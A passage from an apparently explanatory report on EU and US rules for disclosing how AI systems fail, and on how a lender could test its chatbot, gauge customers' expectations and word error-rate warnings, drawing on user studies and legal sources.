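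The marking duty covers text, so it may apply to the lender's chatbot. The lender would probably have to rely on marks that the developer builds into the model, as the Commission encourages developers to do. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The other duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August.

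Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a lender with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

### Teaching staff about AI

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 and is one of the duties the amendment weakened. The original text, preserved in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy. The new text adds that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

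In the preamble to the amendment, the European Parliament and Council say that a strict duty did not suit every kind of business and burdened smaller ones most. They also call AI literacy a strategic priority, whatever the legal duties. Employers must still take account of what their staff know, how they will use the system and whom they will use it on. The lender should therefore train its loan officers on loan applications, and a general video about AI would be a weak way to meet the duty. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether a loan officer knew enough to catch a bad summary, but now it can ask little more than whether the lender did something to help her learn.

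### Instructions for high-risk systems

The Act's most extensive duties to explain failures apply to high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as one example. The lender's second system recommends whether to lend to a person, so it is almost certainly high-risk. The customer chatbot is not, as long as it only answers questions about fees and repayments.

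*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply deployers with instructions for use. The instructions must cover:

- the accuracy the system reached in testing, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people
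- where applicable, information that helps deployers explain and interpret its output
- the measures for human oversight.

All of this must be clear and comprehensible to the deployer. For the lender's system, a useful entry might read: "In our test of 600 past applications, the summary left out a debt in 2% of files with typed bank statements and 9% of files with scanned ones. Read scanned statements yourself."

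Since the lender built the system, it is both the provider that writes these instructions and the deployer that receives them. Its loan officers are not legally deployers, because the European Commission treats employees who follow a company's instructions as part of that company. The officers are protected instead by the deployer's duty to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence and training.

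To write honest instructions, the lender needs information from its suppliers. Under the amended Article 25, when a firm turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must cooperate with that firm, give it access for testing where relevant, and tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". The minimum list in Annex XII omits this information. But the supplier can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms might be enough. A separate paragraph is more relevant to the lender, because it bought access to a model and not to a finished system. That paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A small lender may have little power to negotiate such an agreement with a large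 developer.

Deployers of high-risk systems must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. An applicant would learn from this notice that an AI had assessed her application, but not what the AI had concluded or how reliable it was. Her rights to an explanation of the decision come from other provisions.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If the lender launches its summariser in 2027 and later moves to a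 new version of the model, it may have to find out whether the change is significant enough for the duties to apply.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner if, for example, somebody has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory refusals could qualify. In practice, this duty will start to matter when the high-risk rules take effect.

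| Duty in the AI Act | Who informs whom | Applies from | Does it cover how the AI fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation (Article 53, Annex XII) | Developer informs firms that build on its model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | Only as general "limitations" |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers support their staff's learning | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 | Only if the employer chooses to teach it |
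| Notice of AI (Article 50(1)) | Provider informs people who interact with the system | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Marks and labels (Article 50(2) and (4)) | Provider marks content; deployer labels some of it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks on older systems | No |
| Cooperation (Article 25(2)) | Original supplier informs a firm that makes its system high-risk | 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Yes, unless the supplier has ruled out such use |
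| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system informs deployers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Yes |
| Notice of AI-assisted decisions (Article 26(11)) | Deployer informs affected persons | 2 December 2027 | No |

### American rules against false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban covers most companies, though not banks, which have their own regulators. It generally does not require a company to publish anything about its AI's performance, but a company that makes a claim needs evidence for it.

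The FTC's case against Workado shows how specific that evidence must be. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025, the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The final order bars Workado from making such accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence. The lender could make the same mistake by advertising its chatbot with the developer's test scores, because a model that answers 95% of general finance questions correctly may do much worse on questions about the lender's own repayment terms.

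According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its service, which it called "the world's first robot lawyer", performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the limitations of its legal features.

The ban can also apply to a claim that is misleading because of what the company leaves out. But it gives companies an odd incentive to say nothing about accuracy, because they must be able to defend any error rate they publish, and the FTC has no claim to test if they stay silent.

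### State laws on chatbots and automated decisions

Several states require disclosure that a chatbot is not human, but under different conditions. Maine's law, in force since September 2025, requires a business to notify consumers clearly if its chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. In Utah, most businesses must disclose that a customer is talking to an AI only if the customer clearly asks, but members of licensed occupations must disclose this without being asked in some high-risk conversations. A 2019 California law prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and a clear disclosure is enough to comply.

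The lender could satisfy all three with the notice it already has to show in Ireland. Newer laws in New York and California cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human, and California requires such reminders for users known to be minors. California's law does not cover customer service bots.

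Colorado came closest to requiring companies to explain how their AI systems can fail. Its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have made developers of high-risk systems tell deployers about known or foreseeable limitations. The legislature first postponed the law to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law still requires developers to give deployers some documentation of their systems, and it requires deployers to notify people that they use such systems in important decisions, including decisions on loans. It drops much of what the original required for managing the risk of discrimination.

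### State laws on the most powerful models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of the most powerful models and mainly address catastrophic risks. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also starts in 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

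These laws do very little to help the lender explain its chatbot. Critical safety incidents under SB 53 are events such as the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control that injures somebody, so a model that tells ten thousand borrowers the wrong repayment fee has not caused one. Incident reports go to state officials, not to businesses or customers. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a short report with each new frontier model, but the parts a business could use cover intended uses, supported languages and restrictions, much like Annex XII.

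### Whether the law should require more

In the EU, the disclosure duties that clearly cover failures are all part of the high-risk rules, so none of them applies before December 2027. They also require companies to inform other companies. The AI Act entitles a customer who asks a lender's chatbot about early repayment to know only that she is dealing with an AI. Consumer law may entitle her to more. The European Commission points out that EU law already forbids misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. A lender that knows its chatbot often gets fees wrong and doesn't tell customers might break that rule. But the rule helps only if the lender has found the fault, and consumer law does not require it to look for faults.

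The main argument for lighter duties is their cost to small firms. Suppose that testing the summariser and writing its instructions costs €20,000 a year. That is 20 cents a loan for a bank that makes 100,000 loans a year and €40 for a lender that makes 500. The amended Act lets small companies use a simplified form for technical documentation, which seems better than removing the duty. The cost is also a reason to require more of developers. They already have to write up their evaluation results for regulators, so summarising them for the firms that build on their models would add little work.

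Most failure rates in such a summary are unlikely to reveal trade secrets, though developers may object that they would. A competitor who knows that a model misreads one scanned table in ten learns almost nothing about how to build it. The model's architecture and number of parameters would be more useful to the competitor, and those are already on the Annex XII list. The objection is stronger when people could exploit a failure. For example, an applicant who learns that the summariser skips footnotes could put a debt in one. The lender can tell its loan officers about this failure and leave it out of what it publishes.

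People may also stop reading notices. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and asks for disclosures in proportion to the context. That is a reason not to show more banners, but the lender could add a specific warning to the one it must show anyway: "You are chatting with an AI. It sometimes gets fees wrong, so ask us to confirm before you pay." The Commission says the notice is meant to help people avoid overreliance and judge how far to trust the system. "You are chatting with an AI" can do that only for customers who already have a fair idea of what such systems get wrong.

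## What people already believe about these models

Most of the lender's customers have an opinion about chatbots before they open this one, because they have used others, watched videos about them or heard a colleague complain. A warning that the chatbot sometimes gets fees wrong is of little use to a customer who already checks every figure, and a customer who thinks the chatbot looks up fees in the lender's records may dismiss the warning as a formality. The lender therefore needs to know what customers expect before deciding what to tell them.

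### Judging a model by a few answers

Nobody can try a chatbot on every question, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. This works fairly well for judging other people, because someone who can calculate compound interest can almost certainly add up a column of figures. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced the term "human generalization function" to describe how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes a person's belief about whether it will get another one right.

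People are often wrong to infer from one good answer that a language model will answer similar questions well. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one, sometimes because of a small change in phrasing or formatting. Users cannot tell in advance which prompts the model will get wrong. If a lender's chatbot clearly explains how interest builds up on a loan, a customer may well conclude that it also knows whether her own loan has an early repayment fee.

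Such mistakes affect how well a model performs in use. An ordinary test has a fixed set of questions, but in practice people choose what to ask, partly according to what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues write its performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of uses that people give to question x once they have formed a view of model f, and t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it does not. A more capable model raises t for some questions, but it can also change h for the worse. In their example, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. People correctly conclude that A can do only arithmetic, use it for nothing else, and get only right answers. They assume that B can do all mathematics and give it all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally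 common, a third of B's answers are wrong, even though B can do everything A can.

To measure how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate if they wished. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise it at all, so the researchers searched for pairs that would change people's estimates. A statistical model trained on the survey estimated that the average chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

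Vafa and colleagues then used this statistical model to estimate how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight language models. For users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1. For users who needed to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and roughly equals the average probability people would give to the model failing them. So people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it gets wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. This is probably because GPT-4 gets more of the sample questions right, which raises people's expectations for all questions, including the ones it fails.

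A difference of one percentage point is a poor reason to buy a weaker model, especially since GPT-4 failed fewer questions. It is more useful to know that, for each of the eight models, people would on average expect success on the questions it failed. All eight are now outdated, so a lender can learn little from their scores about the models it would buy today. Customers have fewer failures to predict with a better model, but they may also get less practice at predicting them.

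### How slowly experience corrects people

One problem is that people expect models to behave as they themselves would. In a small additional test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that participants predicted other people's answers better than language models' answers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a series of decision problems, where people's average predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to what humans chose than to what the model chose. People also expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. According to research summarised in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), some people decide that a language model either can or cannot do something, with nothing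 in between.

People's beliefs about a model become more accurate as they use it, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Participants should have started each task afresh, because the AI's accuracy was different for each one, but for every 10 points of extra confidence they had at the end of one task, they began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, they changed their minds in the right direction, but at only about half the rate required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. If a run of mistakes should have cut someone's confidence from 80% to 60%, it would have fallen to about 70%.

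A customer who has spent a month asking a lender's chatbot about opening hours may still have some of her confidence in those answers when she asks it about consolidating her debts.

People may be no warier of an AI tool after seeing it fail at simple tasks than after seeing it fail at complex ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, but people who saw those failures bid 23 cents and people who saw failures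 on complex diagrams bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Diagrams are a narrow test, and failures confined to the simplest ones are easier to spot than a chatbot's. Still, the lender should not count on an obvious mistake to warn customers about less obvious ones.

### What people hear about AI

People also form beliefs about these models from how others describe them. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three short videos that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. They assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one video or none, then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised ratings for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, to 5.00, compared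 with 4.47 in the other groups. It raised ratings for emotional capacities, which included having intentions, to 2.15, compared with 1.62. A second study of 604 people nine months later found the same effect.

Trust in what the models produce was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). In the second study, participants also answered eight hard factual questions with the help of a fictitious assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had seen that video agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups.

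So if the lender markets its chatbot as a "money companion", it may give customers strange ideas about the chatbot's mind without much changing how often they accept its mistakes. Calling it a "tool" may influence customers too, by raising their trust.

The choice of individual verbs probably matters less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 people in the United States several pages of articles to read. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", while others described the same facts in terms of mechanisms. The wording made no substantial difference to people's views on who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace workers or how well safety testing works. Articles warning of grave dangers from AI did change people's views, so the experiment could detect a change. Hou and colleagues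 did not ask about mental capacities, which may be why their result differs from Chen and colleagues'. The lender can reasonably spend less time on whether to say its chatbot "understands" a question and more on what it tells customers about the chatbot's record.

Public discussion tells people a good deal about AI's mistakes and very little about their cause. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about health uses of language models, published between December 2022 and December 2024. The tone was mostly positive and became more so. About 79% of the news articles mentioned problems with the quality of information, such as invented facts or bias. But only 31% of YouTube videos, and under 3% of items from each of the other sources, explained that a language model generates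 new text from probabilities and does not simply retrieve it. (A language model did the sorting. It agreed fairly well with human readers on a sample of 100 items.)

Someone who has heard only that chatbots make mistakes may picture a search engine's mistakes, such as an out-of-date page, and so not expect a chatbot to give a repayment fee that appears in no document. Zhou and colleagues question whether a notice that people are "interacting with AI" prepares them to judge the AI's answers. Their data cover what people could have read or watched about health, but don't show what anyone came to believe.

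### What surveys find

In April 2026 the polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account for *AI Consumer Research*, a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). One question about AI tools in general was "do you trust them to do the following?" The table shows the percentage who said yes.

| Trust AI tools to... | Everyone | Have used AI | Never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
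| Explain things clearly | 57% | 75% | 19% |
| Give useful guidance | 53% | 71% | 17% |
| Admit when they do not know something | 20% | 27% | 5% |
| Avoid giving misleading information | 16% | 23% | 3% |
| Handle personal information responsibly | 15% | 21% | 3% |

Few people trust AI not to mislead them, so hardly anyone will learn anything new from being told that "AI can make mistakes". They lack a way to tell which answers are wrong, and a clear explanation of a fee doesn't help if the fee is wrong. The table also shows that the lender has at least two audiences. People who have never used AI may need persuading that the chatbot can do anything useful.

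Experienced users can be more confidently wrong. The survey asked what people could do if something went wrong after they used a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT for investment advice. 40% correctly answered that none of the formal routes listed was open to them. Another 21% wrongly chose at least one of those routes, such as complaining to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and this rose to 41% among people who already used AI for their finances. These users were about as likely as everyone else to be right but much less likely to say they did not know. A customer misled by a lender's own chatbot can complain to the lender, and the lender should tell her so.

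Among people who had used AI when choosing a financial product, 62% to 80% said they compared its advice with other information, and 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion, depending on the product. But people may not judge their own habits well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that they underestimate how often AI is used and overestimate its benefits on simple tasks.

In their Berkeley survey, Smith and Luka asked people what they wanted to know. Accuracy and privacy came first in both rich and poor countries. Respondents also rated the importance and availability of thirteen kinds of information from 0 to 100. End users most wanted sources, privacy information and signs of how confident the system was, while developers and policymakers cared more about training data and independent audits. People tended to find the information they rated most important the hardest to get,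 and the gap between importance and availability was widest for end users.

Only 32% of the end users had ever opened a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. So the lender cannot assume that customers know about a limitation just because the developer has published it. A customer can also want accuracy without knowing where the chatbot is inaccurate.

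### How the lender can find out

None of these surveys asked the lender's customers about the lender's chatbot. The lender can do that itself with ten sample questions.

1. Pick the questions from real chats, with personal details removed. Include common ones, ones that are costly to get wrong, and a few that look easy but have caused trouble.
2. Put each question to the chatbot 50 times in different wordings, and have staff mark the answers against the fee schedule and loan terms.
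3. Show the questions, without the answers, to about 40 customers. For each one, ask: "If 100 customers asked our chatbot this, how many would get a right answer?"
4. Compare the average guess with the chatbot's record, and write for the largest gaps.

Asking customers for a number works better than asking for a yes or no. If every customer thought the chatbot was right 80% of the time, they would all say yes, and the lender would wrongly conclude that they were certain. Anthis and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each correct prediction during the demonstration. A small prize for the closest guesses would likewise give customers a reason to think about their answers.

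Here are some invented results for five of the ten questions.

| Question | Right answers customers expected, per 100 | Right answers the chatbot gave, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| When are you open on Saturday? | 95 | 98 |
| What does APR mean? | 88 | 96 |
| How much interest would I save by paying £50 more a month? | 91 | 78 |
| Can I repay my loan early without a fee? | 86 | 66 |
| Can you explain the late-payment rules in Polish? | 45 | 94 |

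The largest gap is that customers underestimate the chatbot, and one line on the opening screen would fix it: "You can ask me questions in Polish." The gap on early repayment is smaller but could cost a customer £300. The chatbot gets that question wrong a third of the time, so the lender should send it to staff until the fault is fixed. For the interest calculation, a specific warning is worth adding: "About one in five of my savings estimates is wrong. Ask us to check before you change your payments." With only 40 customers, gaps of less than about ten points could be due to chance. The lender should also look separately at people who have never used a chatbot, because an average can hide opposite mistakes by new and experienced users.

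The lender could also use Vafa and colleagues' before-and-after design. The lender would show customers one good answer, say on what APR means, and ask them again how likely the model is to answer correctly about early repayment fees. If their estimates rise, good answers about APR are creating false confidence about fees, and a warning about fees belongs next to those answers.

Satisfaction scores are not a reliable measure of how well a model performs. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which questioned people before and after they used a chatbot to generate images, concluded that users' ratings reflect their expectations more than the model's performance. A customer who expected a good answer may therefore rate a wrong one highly.

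Loan officers need their own version, which uses ten old applications instead of the questions. The lender would ask them which summaries are likely to leave out a debt, then let them check the summaries against the files.

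## Choosing which capabilities and failures to report

Suppose the lender tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions from real chats, and staff find that it answers 940 correctly. Customers will not read 1,000 results, so the lender has to summarize them in a few sentences. Saying "Our chatbot is 94% accurate" would mislead anyone asking about early-repayment fees, because the chatbot does far worse on those than on other subjects.

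### What an average leaves out

An average does not show whether a model gets the same question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measured this by putting 544 questions to 18 models six times each. Most people find the questions easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants.

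On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Occasional mistakes lower this score sharply. If a model gets a question right on five of its six tries, the question scores 83% on the ordinary measure but 33% on the stricter one, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries exclude the wrong answer.

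Still, 85.8% is higher than it would be if errors fell at random. A model that was right 97% of the time would then give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time (0.97 to the 16th power), so the errors must be concentrated on a minority of questions.

A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but there were few failures on the other three. Mistakes in reading images formed the clearest pattern, and a much broader one. They made up 73% of wrong answers, although people did better on image questions than on any other kind. The lender should therefore test its summariser on scanned bank statements separately from typed ones. It should not reuse the study's error rates, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed.

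The lender should also ask its own test questions several times. If the chatbot always gets the same fee questions wrong, a customer who asks again will get the same wrong answer and may feel reassured. If it gets every fee question wrong 30% of the time at random, a customer who asks twice will get one right and one wrong answer 42% of the time, and can at least see that one of them must be wrong.

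Averages also hide differences between subjects. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 on a broad test of academic knowledge and found their overall scores one percentage point apart. On questions about microeconomic markets, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.3%. On contract law, GPT-5.4 led by 88.9% to 77.8%. Such figures need care, because the contract-law scores would fit a set of only nine questions, in which case the models differed by one answer.

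### Two measures of a failure pattern

A failure pattern is a describable kind of request on which a model is wrong unusually often. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

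Coverage measures how much of the problem a warning would address, and the error ratio measures how well the warning separates bad answers from good ones. A warning about "complex questions" might have high coverage and still be useless, because it would also discourage people from trusting many correct answers.

The error ratio is easy to confuse with the error rate. A ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, so a third of the answers are wrong. Stringham and colleagues used 0.5 as their cutoff but say the right cutoff depends on the setting. They suggest that even a ratio of 0.33 (one answer in four wrong) may deserve attention in medical diagnosis.

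They then checked whether such groups exist, using questions that other researchers had labelled by subject or skill. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups above the cutoff, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2%. Both models are old, and two are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that as a model improves, there may be fewer patterns to learn and more of the remaining errors may fall outside them.

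### Teaching people where a model fails

To turn test results into something people can use, Stringham and colleagues describe a pipeline with four stages:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and sort its answers into right and wrong.
2. Use an automated method to find groups of errors and describe each one in plain language.
3. Turn the descriptions into advice, such as "do not use the model for linear equations", and teach it with practice questions.
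4. Test whether the people who took the lesson do better.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, were the first to carry out all four. In one task, people spotted traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of an image-recognition model. Those who had taken the lesson were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had the model's help but no lesson. In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, and the lesson did not improve their scores, which were 74.4% with the lesson and 75.0% without it.

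Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons for the null result. GPT-3.5 was far better at the questions than the participants, who scored 52.8% on their own, so knowing when to distrust it helped them little. It also gave a short explanation with each answer, which sometimes expressed uncertainty. A third possible reason is that everybody in the study, including those without the lesson, first saw a card with general information about the model and its accuracy, so the comparison measured only what the lesson added to the card.

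Stringham and colleagues suspected that the descriptions themselves were poor. They tested four automated methods on groups they already knew to be error-prone, and had a language model score how closely the best description matched each group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The model's scores agreed closely with a person's.

| Method | How it looks for patterns | Average score, from worst test to best |
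|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | GPT-4o reads the questions the model got wrong and describes what they share | 2.9 to 4.5 |
| D5 | GPT-4o contrasts those questions with ones the model got right | 2.4 to 3.4 |
| IntegrAI, from Mozannar and colleagues | Software groups similar questions; GPT-4o describes each group and refines the description with counterexamples | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Mapper graphs | Software links overlapping clusters of questions and merges those with many errors; GPT-4o describes the result | 1.7 to 4.5 |

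A description with a low score can teach users something harmful. One known weakness was multiplying and dividing fractions. A description that scored 2 listed the weakness as mainly adding and subtracting them, so a student who believed it would have been careful with the wrong problems.

Direct prompting did best overall and is also the cheapest. The lender could paste its 60 wrong answers into a language model and ask what they have in common. But the scores count only the known patterns a method finds, with no deduction for invented ones, so the lender should check every suggested pattern on fresh questions. Chen, Li and colleagues check this way by finding weak groups with half the questions and testing them on the other half. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches automatically for new failures and groups them into recurring kinds, and it found a much wider range than fixed tests had.

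### What people learned from the lesson

For the last stage, Stringham and colleagues changed the measure of success and asked people only whether they would use the model for each question, because someone may correctly judge that a model will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged the same 20 questions before and after a lesson that used the 2023 descriptions. Eighteen improved, and the effect was large (Cohen's d of 0.88, p = 0.0009).

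This result is encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody took the test twice without the lesson, so practice could explain some of the gain. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that none of the descriptions covered, possibly only because people had learned when to answer "uncertain".

The results by subject are more useful for drafting a warning. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, which the descriptions mentioned, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, which they did not mention. The lesson said the model was good at sociology, and people seem to have assumed that this included moral questions. They predicted failure on 16 of these questions before the lesson and on only 3 afterwards.

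Praise for a model can do as much damage as a bad warning. If a lender says its chatbot is good at explaining loans, some customers will assume that includes fees. A narrower statement is safer: "In our November 2026 test, the chatbot answered 98 out of every 100 questions about opening hours correctly."

### Choosing the lender's warnings

Here is how the lender's 60 wrong answers might be distributed.

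| Kind of question | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-repayment fees | 90 | 27 | 30% | 45% | 0.43 |
| Savings from paying more each month | 40 | 8 | 20% | 13% | 0.25 |
| Late-payment charges | 120 | 6 | 5% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Joint accounts | 5 | 3 | 60% | 5% | 1.50 |
| Everything else | 745 | 16 | 2% | 27% | 0.02 |

The chatbot got 27 of the 90 questions about early-repayment fees wrong (30%), compared with 33 of the 910 other questions (3.6%).

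A strict cutoff of 0.5 would exclude this group, although it contains nearly half of all the errors. The lender would warn customers only about joint accounts, based on just five questions. With so few, the true error rate for joint accounts could be anywhere from about 23% to 88%. The lender should write fifty more questions about joint accounts and test again.

The number of people affected is another reason to warn about the fees. Suppose customers ask 20,000 questions a month, in roughly the same mix as the test. A 6% error rate then means 1,200 wrong answers, of which 540 concern early repayment. If customers were wrongly told there was no fee in 19 of the test's 27 wrong answers about early repayment, that would happen about 380 times a month. If one in ten of those customers repaid early and paid an unexpected £300, they would lose £11,400 a month in total.

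The lender can also work out a cutoff from the stakes. Checking an answer is worthwhile when

error rate × cost of a mistake > cost of checking.

If a mistake costs a customer £300 and calling the lender takes £5 worth of their time, checking is worthwhile whenever more than 1.7% of answers are wrong. The 0.5 cutoff, at which a third of answers are wrong, would suit a case where checking costs a third as much as the mistake. This is a simplification, since some mistakes cost nothing and a call may not catch every mistake. But it shows why a cutoff chosen for exam questions is poorly suited to questions about fees.

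The formula depends on customers having a better source than the chatbot. They have one for fees, because staff can look them up in the schedule. Without such an alternative, a warning leaves people doubting an answer they cannot improve on, as happened to some participants in the 2023 experiment.

The lender should try to remove the failure before writing any warning, for instance by having the system copy fees straight from the schedule or pass fee questions to staff. The system will still miss some of these questions, because customers ask about fees without using the word ("what if I just clear the whole thing in March?"), so the lender needs a warning for those cases.

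After launch, the lender can supplement its test results with customers' reports, as long as it accounts for which failures customers are able to notice. *MonitrLLM* (2026) sorted users' reports of their own conversations with models by type of request. In a small sample, it found failure rates of 32.0% for coding, 26.9% for information and explanations, and 11.8% for mathematics. Programmers usually find out quickly when code does not run, but a borrower wrongly told that there is no fee may not find out for months.

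### Putting an error rate into words

If the lender describes mistakes about fees as "common", readers may overestimate how often they happen, as they do with side effects in medicine leaflets. European guidance once told drug companies to call a side effect "common" if it affected between 1 and 10 people in 100. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of ten randomised trials and found that people who read "common" estimated the risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who read a number. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, in which the average estimate was 18.0% for "rare" and 2.1% for the equivalent number.

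Readers also interpret the same word differently. Average readings of "common" ranged from 34% to 71% across the studies reviewed in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. Numbers work better, but in the trials that Büchter and colleagues analysed, at most half of the people given a number gave the correct risk afterwards.

Other health research offers advice on presenting numbers. According to *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, readers compare numbers more easily when they are all "out of 100", and find round numbers easier to follow than decimals. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* advises writers to say which group a number refers to. "The chance of an error is 30%" could mean 30% of all answers or 30% of answers about fees.

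For customers, the lender could write:

"In our November 2026 test, this chatbot got 30 out of every 100 questions about early-repayment fees wrong, compared with 4 out of every 100 on other subjects. Ask our staff to confirm the fee before you repay."

Staff need more detail, including the direction of the error and the size of the test:

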